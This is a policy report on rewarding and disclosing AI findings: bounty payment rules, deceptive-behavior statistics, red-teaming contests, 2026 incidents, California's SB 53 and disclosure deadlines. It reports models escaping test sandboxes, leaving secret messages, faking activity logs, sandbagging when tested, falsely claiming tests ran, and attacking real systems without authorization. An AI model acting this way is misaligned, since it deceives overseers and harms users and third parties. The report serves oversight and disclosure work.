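Finders should test a model's hacking ability only on copies of software running on their own computers, or on a simulated network that the payer supplies. Other companies' websites, servers and accounts should be off limits, even if the finder is sure of doing no damage. AI agents need firmer limits than people do, because an agent can try thousands of things before anyone notices it has left the test. The finder should block the agent's access to everything except the target and the model itself. The payer should not reward evidence gathered by breaking these rules, however convincing it is.

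The payer also knows how many flaws a simulated target contains, so it can count the ones the model missed. A finder's list of successes, like the one in Report B, leaves out the failures.

Testers should be identifiable. Anthropic requires participants in its ordinary security bounty to use a special email address and tag their web traffic with their HackerOne name. A capability program could do the same, so that the developer's staff can tell a test from an attack. Identifying testers might also let honest finders do penetration testing and bug bounty work, which Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block until Anthropic has better ways to limit such uses to people it trusts.

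When a model finds a real flaw in someone else's software, the finder should stop at the least harmful proof that the flaw exists, tell the software's maintainers, and collect whatever bounty they normally pay. Whoever pays for the capability report should keep that reward separate and not pay per flaw, because finders would then run the model on as many programs as possible and overwhelm volunteer maintainers with reports, as has already happened at curl. The payer should give the reward only if the finder has reported every flaw to the maintainers and sold none to brokers.

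Maintainers who receive these reports may have no budget for checking them. If a test turns up 30 flaws in volunteer-run projects, and each takes three hours to check at $100 an hour, the payer could fund all the checking for $9,000.

### What should happen to Report B?

The researcher should send the flaws to the maintainers and a short notice to the payer. The notice should give the model's name and version, the number and general kinds of flaws the model found, what the search cost, which tools the researcher used, and whether an older model could do the same. The payer doesn't need the flaws themselves or any working attacks.

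Anthropic's scale assigns a level only to jailbreaks, and nothing in Report B suggests that the researcher used one. The capability-gain axis still applies. The payer should fix the baseline on the day the notice arrives and run its own test on 50 private programs, as described earlier.

In the invented results of that test, the new model barely beat an older, free one with the same tools, so Report B earns no capability reward. The researcher should get a flat fee of perhaps $5,000 for well-documented work and keep any bounties from the software's owners. The tools turned out to be the dangerous part, but the payer shouldn't offer extra for them, because that would pay people to build better attack tools. The payer should warn defenders that a free model with good tools can already find many of these flaws.

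If the new model had been far ahead, the researcher would have earned perhaps $20,000 on top of the fee, with half paid immediately and half after an outside examiner repeated the result on fresh programs.

With Fable 5, such a lead would also mean that the classifiers had failed. The researcher could report this through Anthropic's HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks, but would earn nothing. That is too little for a finding that could show that Anthropic's main defense against hackers doesn't work.

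## How can deceptive behavior be rewarded when testers can provoke it?

Reports A and B would take some expertise to fake, but anyone can fake Report C by telling an agent to claim that it ran the tests and leaving that instruction out of the transcript. A payer therefore needs to see the whole conversation and find out how often the model makes false statements when nobody is trying to provoke them.

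### Spontaneous, induced and instructed deception

Deception is spontaneous if a model misleads someone during an ordinary task and nothing in the conversation encourages it. It is induced if the tester makes a false answer more likely without asking for one, for example by setting an impossible task with a deadline. It is instructed if somebody tells the model to lie or to play a character who lies.

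Reports of spontaneous deception are worth the most to a payer, because this deception will happen to people who did nothing to cause it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a case reported by METR in which a model assigned to update a web app instead took a screenshot of a fake version, though nobody had asked for a fake.

The value of reporting induced deception depends on how often ordinary users create the same conditions. If a model lies in 20% of conversations in which the user threatens to shut it down, and one conversation in 1,000 contains such a threat, the threats produce one lie in 5,000 conversations. A spontaneous lie in 0.5% of all conversations would be 25 times as common, though the transcripts would probably be less dramatic. A rare lie can still matter if it does enough damage. For example, an agent that finds its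 task impossible could cause serious harm by concealing just once that it had deleted a database.

Instructed deception is usually worth nothing as a behavior finding, because the model did what the tester told it. It can be evidence of a capability if the payer wants to know how convincingly a model can lie. It can also be a safeguard finding if the instruction comes from someone other than the victim. For example, a shop might tell its chatbot to lie to customers about refunds, even though the developer may have promised that the model would refuse.

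The line between ordinary wording and pressure is often unclear. The payer can settle most cases by rerunning the conversation without the suspicious part and seeing how far the rate of false statements falls.

### One lie in a thousand tries

If a model deceives in a fraction r of its runs, the chance of seeing this at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

If a model lies in 0.5% of its runs, a finder who runs it 1,000 times has about a 99.3% chance of getting at least one transcript that shows it lying. That transcript would look no different if the model lied in half its runs.

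Finders can also select among prompts. Suppose a finder writes 100 prompts and runs each one 20 times, and every prompt has a true deception rate of 5%. There is an 80% chance that at least one prompt will show deception in four or more of its 20 runs, a rate of 20% or higher. The finder may sincerely believe that this prompt is special. If the payer runs it again, the rate will fall back to about 5%.

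Payment should depend on new runs carried out by the payer. Before starting, the payer should fix the prompt, the tools, the model version, the number of runs and the definition of a false statement. It should count every new run, including those that crash, and exclude the finder's own runs. If a behavior occurs in 0.5% of runs, the payer needs about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 200 runs, it would miss the behavior 37% of the time and might wrongly reject an honest report.

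A low rate of deception shouldn't disqualify a finding. OpenAI's rule that a hijack must work at least half the time would exclude nearly all spontaneous deception. Yet an agent that handles a million tasks a day and lies in 0.5% of them would mislead people 5,000 times a day.

Paying more for a higher rate of deception also lets finders increase their reward by adding pressure to the task. The payer should base most of the reward on a version of the task without that pressure. It could add a smaller amount for the pressured version if the developer's records show that real users often write that way.

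### Hackers at DEF CON

One public event, an exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, came close to these rules. The organizers invited attendees to find flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people took part and filed 200 reports in two days, and the organizers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

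Reviewers asked whether a problem was important, whether the data supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. Because of the last requirement, the developer had to state what the model was for before anyone could show that the model fell short. A program for deceptive behavior would need similar statements, such as a promise that an agent reports tests as passed only if it has run them.

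The event's software recorded every prompt and every answer, so participants couldn't submit only the failures. Some still misread their results or tried to overstate them, and spot checks found reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

Most participants were used to ordinary software, where a single working attack proves that a flaw exists. Reviewers wanted evidence of a systematic failure and sent most reports back at the first stage. To keep people from losing interest, the reviewers introduced a $50 award for an interesting single example, alongside $500 for a demonstrated pattern. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks for $50 each, and by the end of the first day the reviewers had stopped paying for single jailbreaks. One security engineer, frustrated by both decisions, then documented broader failures and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given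 up without the early $50 payments, so they recommend keeping a small award but limiting it.

The exercise is less encouraging about whether a crowd will look for deception. Most reports were about getting harmful output past OLMo's filter, even though the rules also covered harmless output that contradicted the documentation. In one exception, a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The documentation seemed to allow this, and the institute changed it to rule out legal advice. A payer who wants reports of false statements should probably run a separate program that doesn't accept jailbreaks.

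The reports were hard to review. McGregor and colleagues compare each one to a small scientific paper that needs peer review, and they had to consult legal experts about some of them. They most wanted a tool that would let participants label each answer, for instance as safe or unsafe. For deception, such labels would let a reviewer check a sample of 50 answers instead of reading a thousand. The reviewers also discovered during the event that they had set up OLMo's filter more permissively than intended, so some of the flaws came from the setup rather than the model.

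### OpenAI's half-million-dollar contest

OpenAI offered far more money a year later. On August 5, 2025, it released the weights of gpt-oss-20b, a model that can run on most desktops and laptops with 16GB of memory, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. The same day, it opened a $500,000 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to find previously unreported vulnerabilities or harmful behaviors of any kind in the model. Each team of up to five people had 21 days to submit one entry, and ten winners would receive $50,000 apiece, according to the news site Turkmenportal. An entry could contain up to five findings, each backed by reproducible experiments. The judges came from OpenAI and other leading laboratories.

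More than 5,900 people signed up for OpenAI's red-teaming challenge, and over 600 entries were ranked, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by MCML, a German research center with a team in the top 20. That team had studied weaknesses in safeguards that rely on a model's reasoning. The company Holistic AI, whose findings concerned AI agents, was one of the ten winners. Another winning project got past the model's safeguards, according to ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*.

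The contest attracted work on deception. In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, ndurner reports receiving an honorable mention from the judges for a study of "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model underperforms when it appears to recognize a test. But the prize money was for the ten winners, so the study apparently earned none.

Two features of the contest made it poorly suited to finding deception. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) points out that the contest rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities. Novelty is reasonable to want in a jailbreak, but a common lie that everyone already knows about would score poorly, even though the most important facts about a false statement are how often the model makes it and to whom. Entrants could also run the model on their own computers as often as they liked, so the judges lacked the kind of record that DEF CON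 had of failed attempts.

A model with public weights never changes, so judges can run a finalist's prompt 1,000 times on the same model the finalist used, and anyone who doubts the result can do so too. A future contest could award half the score for the idea and half for how often the prompt produces deceptive behavior in the judges' own runs.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The most alarming findings about model behavior in 2026 came from cybersecurity tests in which models entered real companies' systems, not from bounties or contests.

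| Incident | How it came to light | What outsiders had noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI later traced it to its own test | An attack by an AI agent, but not whose |
| Claude models enter three organizations' systems | Anthropic searched records of 141,006 test runs | Nothing, at the two organizations it could reach |
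| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters real systems | Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 acts without permission on the internet | The UK AI Security Institute reported it from its own testing | – |

OpenAI had confined its models to a closed test environment, but they broke out and searched for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked it to its models, the public broadcaster KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. METR later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

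OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A partner's test environment had an open internet connection that neither company knew about. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. The library's own security software removed the package within about an hour. Outsiders could see the malicious code but could not have known that a model had written it during a test.

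The first search missed the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious. The UK institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Government testers could see what the model did because they were running it, whereas a bounty hunter with an ordinary account can see only what it does in their own conversations.

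An outsider without the transcripts can observe what a public model says and does in those conversations, and how an attack affects the outsider's own systems. The outsider cannot see unreleased models, failed attempts or the total number of runs. Even invited investigators see only what the company allows. OpenAI limited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to 18 days of activity, and both groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Anthropic has promised METR wider access, including to employees, who may share confidential information.

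Knowing the number of runs doesn't settle how common a behavior is, either. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic later recreated the essentials of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The recreation was built to give the models an opportunity for such an action, which most of the original runs presumably didn't, so a payer who publishes a rate has to publish the test conditions with it.

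### Can a model explain its own behavior?

The Claude incidents also show how easily a reader can misinterpret a transcript. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it had relied too heavily on the model's statements about its beliefs. Mythos 5 had repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real.

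Anthropic tested this by restarting runs from a chosen point, sometimes after editing the evidence shown to the model, and observing what the model did next (a method called resampling). Clearer evidence that the systems were real changed Mythos 5's actions very little until that evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue its attack when the edited transcript contained signs that nobody had authorized the attack.

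Resampling can also correct an overly favorable impression. An unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the target was real, which looked like good judgment, but it continued the attack in most reruns.

This technique would be useful to a payer because the original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Repeating a 10-hour task 600 times would take 6,000 hours of an agent's work, but restarting it shortly before the false statement might take minutes. But every rerun includes whatever went wrong earlier, so the result applies only to conversations that have already reached that point.

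Finders shouldn't earn anything extra for a confession. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 after the incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. A tester who asks "why did you lie to me?" may get an answer that merely fits the question. Automatic graders can also be misled. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. It is safer for payment rules to define deception as a mismatch between what a model said and what the records show it did, without considering its intentions.

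By that definition, some of the 2026 incidents were not deceptive. Anthropic found reckless behavior and biased reasoning but no attempt to hide evidence, whereas OpenAI's agents falsified logs.

### What California's law covers

California has a law on reporting such events, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm:

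- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

The fourth is deception, and here the law doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception doesn't count if it occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

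A state official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena read the exception the same way, and think the increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest requirement to meet. They wrote in July, when the public didn't know whether the agents had hidden anything. METR's finding about the faked logs came out in late August, after the hearing, and strengthens the case for reporting.

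The exception is sensible, for much the same reason that a payer should discount deception a tester has asked for. Without it, every successful test for deception might count as an incident, and developers would have a reason to test less. But with it, a developer could learn from such a test that mild pressure makes its model conceal things in most runs, and have no duty to report this as an incident. Some of this information may still become public, because large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model.

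Members of the public can also report incidents, through a confidential website described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. They must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. The office "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public, and the law offers no reward. An outsider would also struggle to explain why an event qualifies, since evidence that a model deceived its developer is usually in the developer's own records.

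Arnold and Llerena say that New York and Illinois use the same definition, and argue that it requires developers to know too much before they report anything. In November 2026, California officials recommended expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### What should happen to Report C?

SB 53 does not help the user whose agent claimed to have run tests, because the agent misled a customer rather than its developer and nothing suggests a catastrophic risk. The report should go to the developer.

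The user should first supply the whole conversation, and the developer should check it against its logs. Suppose the missing part shows that the user had complained an hour earlier about hearing nothing but excuses, and wanted the program finished by noon. This is pressure, but of a kind that any busy customer might apply. The developer then runs three versions of the task 1,000 times each and has a script compare every claim about tests with the log. The results, again invented, might be:

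| Version of the task | False claims in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| No complaint or deadline | 6 |
| The user's own wording | 42 |
| An instruction to report success whatever happens | 870 |

Report C is then a sound behavior finding. The agent sometimes makes the false claim spontaneously, plausibly between 0.2% and 1.3% of the time, and the user's impatience made the claim about seven times as likely. The last row shows only that the agent usually follows instructions, so it shouldn't affect the payment.

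The user should receive about $300 for a complete conversation that matches the logs, and perhaps $2,000 more because the rate in the plain version exceeds a threshold the developer published in advance, say 0.1%. If the plain version had produced no false claims in 1,000 runs, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%. The user would then keep the $300 and might earn a small bonus for showing the effect of the deadline.

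The developer should pay for this pattern only once. Otherwise someone could run the agent 1,000 times, find six real cases of it making a false claim, and request a reward for each, much as participants at DEF CON did with jailbreaks. Later reports still help count how many people the problem affects, but a button next to the agent's answer would collect those without a reward.

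## Who should be told of a finding, and when?

The user behind Report C could post the whole conversation online without endangering anyone, but the biologist behind Report A could endanger people by posting the transcripts, because anyone could read them. People in software security have argued for decades about who should hear of a flaw first, and their answers are a good place to start.

### Four ways to disclose a software flaw

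A finder can tell only the software's maker (the vendor) and let it decide when everyone else hears. The argument for this is that publicity before a fix puts users at risk. Google Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, reports that the company's researchers followed this rule for over a decade with disappointing results. Vendors took more than six months to fix many of the flaws and never fixed some of them.

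A finder can also publish everything immediately. People who run the software can then protect themselves, and the vendor can't ignore the problem. But attackers learn of the flaw at the same time, so immediate publication makes most sense if they probably know already. In April 2026 a contributor to oss-sec, a mailing list about open-source security, was "sorely tempted" to assume that attackers already know about any flaw someone finds with a language model.

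Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise. Under Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy, the team reports a flaw to the vendor privately and gives it 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. If not, the team publishes them on day 90. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days.

In January 2015, Project Zero published flaws in Microsoft software two days before Microsoft released a fix, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. The next month, Project Zero began giving vendors 14 extra days if they had a fix on the way. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws it had reported in time. One vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years, though it might have improved without a deadline. Project Zero argues that publishing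 the few unfixed flaws does little to help attackers, because each is usually only one part of a working attack and a fix tends to follow soon.

A deadline is harder to manage when many vendors have the same flaw, because the finder may not know all of them, and a vendor that announces its fix early exposes the others. A neutral coordinator can notify them all at the same time, as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that no single vendor can then suppress a finding indefinitely. Using a coordinator also means that more people know about the flaw before it is fixed. Project Zero refuses most requests to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower fixes.

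### Anthropic's 30-day deadline

In November 2026, Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines for flaws it finds with Claude and reports to others, effective for reports sent from January 1, 2027. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) compares the old and new deadlines.

| | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a high or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
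| Publication of any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Silence before Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a fix and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publication of a flaw already under attack | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic's reason for a shorter deadline is that AI has made others more likely to find the same flaw and has made fixes faster to write. Before 2017, RAND measured the chance of someone else finding a flaw in the first 90 days at under 1%. At that rate, a shorter deadline would make little difference. But if the chance were 10% each month, the risk of someone else finding the flaw before publication would be 27% with a 90-day deadline and 10% with a 30-day one.

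The shorter deadline protects users only if maintainers can meet it, and many may be unable to. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of the flaws, about one in eight, had been fixed. Some of those reports were recent, and maintainers don't always announce a fix. Still, Project Zero took eleven years to report fewer than half as many flaws, often to large companies with security staff. A deadline can speed up a vendor that has been delaying a fix, but it does little when the maintainer is a volunteer with too much work already.

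Anthropic makes some allowance for this. According to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company includes a suggested fix where it can, agrees on a pace before sending one project a large batch, and may give 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress. Zorz reports that Anthropic was still withholding details of serious flaws after its old 90-day deadline had passed, and gave those maintainers another 30 days.

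These deadlines, which give an unpaid maintainer 30 days to deal with a serious flaw, don't bind Anthropic when it receives a report about a flaw of its own. In the May 2026 rules of its security bounty, Anthropic supports a researcher's right to publish, but asks researchers to tell nobody that a flaw exists until they have written confirmation from the company. The rules set no deadline for that confirmation, so a researcher who complies could wait indefinitely.

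### What changes when the flaw is in a model

A disclosure deadline makes sense when the vendor can fix the flaw. Developers can partly fix jailbreaks, since they can train a classifier to block one within weeks, even if a variant later gets through. They usually can't fix a dangerous capability. Publishing its details after 90 days would punish the developer for failing to do something nobody knows how to do, and would expose the public for as long as the model remained available.

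Project Zero's rule for vendors that decline to fix a flaw would be even worse for AI. It publishes the technical details, reasoning that if the vendor doesn't see a security problem, nobody needs to keep the flaw secret. This could release the most dangerous AI findings first. Project Zero's argument that publication hardly helps attackers also fails for many jailbreaks, because a jailbreak may be a paragraph that anyone can paste into a chatbot.

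But a developer with no deadline can do nothing, so the deadline for a capability should require a decision instead of a fix. By a set date, the developer would have to state whether it will restrict access, strengthen its safeguards or leave the model alone, and give its reasons.

Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so a finder who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that developers should tell one another about significant risks. The Frontier Model Forum has since arranged for its members to share such information, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members share.

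Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to deal with because the developer can release a safer version but can't change the copies people already have. Companies that run the model for customers can add filters, so they need a warning too.

Even a summary can be hazardous. Project Zero points out that announcing a flaw in a complex program tells attackers almost nothing, because all such programs have flaws. The same is true of announcing that someone has jailbroken a chatbot. But announcing that a chatbot is unusually good at one step in making a weapon tells a malicious person which model to ask and what to ask about. Other researchers matched Google's secret quantum circuits only about two months after learning that the circuits existed.

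The three sample reports therefore need different treatment. Report C can become public once the developer has had a chance to check its logs. In Report B, the flaws in other people's software need the ordinary disclosure deadlines, but the researcher can describe the model's general success rate at any time. For Report A, the public should hear only that a report about biology exists and how serious it is.

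### Proposals for shared reporting

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a flaw-reporting system that would cover all developers. Longpre and Appel summarize it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). Finders would fill in a standard form that names the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identifies the policy it violates. For a flaw in a model's output, they should also state how often relevant prompts produce bad answers. That information would have saved the developer some trouble with Report C.

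The form would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center. The center would pass it to everyone who might need to act, including suppliers of training data, developers, websites that host models, makers of apps and government agencies, and to the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the delay and handle requests to extend it. This process suits a jailbreak that affects many products but suits Report A badly, because instructions for reproducing the help could reach a dozen organizations, most of which could do nothing about it.

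Longpre and colleagues built part of this system in FLARE-AI. They first compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws. The number of questions ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on one from the research organization MITRE. Only three let people report anonymously, and only two included a question about whether the finder had already gone public. Recipients said this information was critical for deciding what to handle first. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

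FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are compulsory, and a thorough finder can fill in up to 30. The finished report is in a format that recipients' software can read. The finder can download it without the system storing it, or send it to several recipients at once, chosen from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the model named in the report.

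There is little evidence yet that FLARE-AI works. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found before, and the team fixed problems the researchers noticed, such as unclear terms and the lack of an "unknown" option. Nobody has measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or helps developers respond faster. If a finder says a report involves child abuse material, the form stops and directs them to the proper authorities, because merely possessing such material can be a crime. The form needs a similar stop for biological weapons, so that a frightened biologist doesn't send transcripts to dozens of recipients.

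*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for reporting dangerous capabilities rather than flaws. Finders would report a capability to the developer and to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would collect only the information it needs to decide which defenders should know, where a defender is anyone who can reduce the harm. The system aims to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability. That goal makes sense even if nobody can remove the capability from the model.

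In one of their scenarios, a company discovers during training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The coordinator tells the federal cybersecurity agency, which checks the result. Agencies then use the model to find and repair weaknesses, so that when a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect. In the other, outside biologists find that a design tool has become better at producing workable viruses. The defenders include companies that sell DNA, which improve their screening.

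O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the coordinator would need about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 each. They expected most reports to come from five to ten leading developers. The proposal was meant to strengthen reporting rules under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, government and industry still have no established way to share information about biological risks from AI.

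### Secrecy agreements

No such coordinator exists, so a finder's contract with the developer often determines who hears about a finding. OpenAI's biology bounties require testers to keep everything they do confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's program for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's consent.

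Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because if someone posts a jailbreak before the developer has blocked it, criminals can use it. A binding agreement also lets the developer give testers things it couldn't safely give to strangers, such as its test questions or a model with weaker safeguards.

None of this explains why testers should stay silent about a jailbreak that no longer works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements protect developers' reputations more than the public, and that it isn't clear whether a tester may warn a second developer. If a jailbreak also works on two rivals' models, a $50,000 reward partly pays the tester not to tell those rivals, whether or not the developer intends this.

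The agreements also put people off. One person interested in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that signing one "in this area is a lot to ask". Those who refuse have few alternatives. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the company's model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

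Developers can manage with less secrecy, as Anthropic has done twice. Its unpaid program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement, and lets finders tell other developers and publish once they have agreed on timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure on Anthropic after the Fable 5 shutdown. That seems plausible, but answers about biology are also harder to make harmless, which justifies keeping the answers themselves secret.

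The other case is Project Glasswing, whose partners originally had to keep their findings inside the program. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic let them share findings and tools with outsiders if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, those outsiders may include other companies, government agencies, journalists and the public. A congressman had written to Anthropic's chief executive about the restrictions.

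Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would keep harmful answers and complete prompts secret but let testers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. Testers could tell governments and any other affected developer at any time. This would protect the public nearly as well as the current agreements do, so a developer that refused it would have to explain what else it was protecting.

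### Announcements, expiry dates and escalation

One compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing is to announce that a finding exists without explaining it. Since July 2025 Project Zero has done this on a trial basis about a week after each report, naming the vendor, the product and the deadline. Willis (2025) explains that a chip maker may finish a fix long before phone makers pass it on to their customers, and that phone makers who see an early announcement know to start asking about the fix. Companies that build products on somebody else's AI model are in a similar position to the phone makers.

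Project Zero's announcements don't include severity. Adding it would help those companies decide whether to act, but it would also help attackers choose which models to target. For weapons-related findings, the announcement could include the severity and a broad subject but leave out the developer's name until the developer has had time to respond.

Another compromise is to have secrecy expire on a fixed date, so that the developer can't delay publication by withholding permission or ignoring emails. The agreement should set a separate date for each part of the report that can be published. The public can safely learn within a week that a jailbreak exists, and can learn how it works perhaps a month after the fix. The most dangerous answers should stay secret permanently.

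A finder can also go to a public body if the developer does nothing. Anthropic's own policy would be a fair model, with the finder turning to someone else after 15 days without a response. But the public body might overreact, as the US government may have done with Fable 5, or keep the flaw for its own use, so it is safer to go to a neutral coordinator first. The finder should tell the public body if the developer still doesn't respond, or immediately if people are already using the finding to cause harm.

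### One jailbreak, three developers

Suppose a finder discovers a jailbreak that gets a chatbot from Alder, an invented company, to answer biology questions it should refuse. The finder sends the jailbreak, but no transcripts, to a neutral coordinator. The coordinator confirms that it works, tries it on other companies' models, and finds that it also works on Birch's and Cedar's. Alder and Birch run their models only on their own servers, while Cedar's model is open-weight. All three companies have agreed to the coordinator's rules. Day 0 is the day the coordinator tells them about the jailbreak.

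| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The coordinator tells all three developers and the main companies that host Cedar's model. |
| 7 | It announces a serious biology jailbreak that affects several developers, without naming them. |
| 12 | Alder blocks the jailbreak, and the coordinator checks that simple variants fail too. |
| 15 | Birch hasn't replied, so the coordinator tells a government body that tests AI models. |
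| 18 | Birch replies and starts work. It later asks for 14 more days. |
| 30 | The deadline arrives. The coordinator names Alder, which has fixed the problem, and Cedar, which has released a safer version. It says that a third developer has until day 44. |
| 41 | Birch blocks the jailbreak, and the coordinator names it. |
| 71 | The finder may publish the type of weakness, how often the jailbreak worked and how long each developer took. |
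| 365 | The coordinator reviews whether the exact prompt still needs to be secret. |

The coordinator tells all three on the same day so that none of them learns about the problem from a rival's announcement. It names Cedar on day 30, even though old copies of Cedar's model are still vulnerable, because the people running those copies need to know to update. It withholds Birch's name a little longer because Birch is still working on a fix. If Birch had missed the day 44 deadline, the coordinator would have named it as unprotected but kept the prompt secret. The prompt stays secret after day 71 because it still works on the old copies of Cedar's model.

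No coordinator has this much authority today. A finder could approximate the schedule by using FLARE-AI to send a short notice to the three developers and the CERT Coordination Center, but Birch could ignore it.

The payment must also suit the schedule. If Alder offered $50,000 for secrecy and the others offered nothing, the finder would earn the most by telling only Alder. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers fund bounties jointly. The coordinator could then pay the finder $30,000, $10,000 from each company, as soon as it confirmed the jailbreak. It should pay the same amount even if the jailbreak affects only Alder's model, so that the finder gains nothing by adapting it to other models.

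## What legal protection do outside testers have, and what should it cover?

A finder who reports one jailbreak to three developers may be admitting to breaking all three companies' terms of service. Each company could close the finder's account or sue, and a prosecutor might investigate if the finder kept dangerous answers. A safe harbor is a promise or a law that protects good-faith testers from such consequences if they follow stated rules. Several companies have made such promises, but a company can waive only its own claims, not those of other companies or prosecutors.

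### Risks from testing and risks from the result

| Risk | What creates it | Who can act | Can the developer's promise remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Testing | The developer | Yes |
| Lawsuit for breaking the terms of service | Testing | The developer | Yes |
| Computer-crime law | Testing | The developer, other victims, prosecutors | Partly |
| Copyright law on bypassing technical protections | Testing | Copyright owners, prosecutors | Partly |
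| Offenses about weapon or terrorist information | Keeping or sharing the result | Prosecutors | No |
| Offenses about child-abuse images | Making or keeping the result | Prosecutors | No |

The first four risks can exist even if the model refuses every request, but the last two depend mainly on what the tester ends up holding, and they remain even if the developer invited the test. The biologist behind Report A therefore faces more risk than the user behind Report C, who only used an agent as its maker intended.

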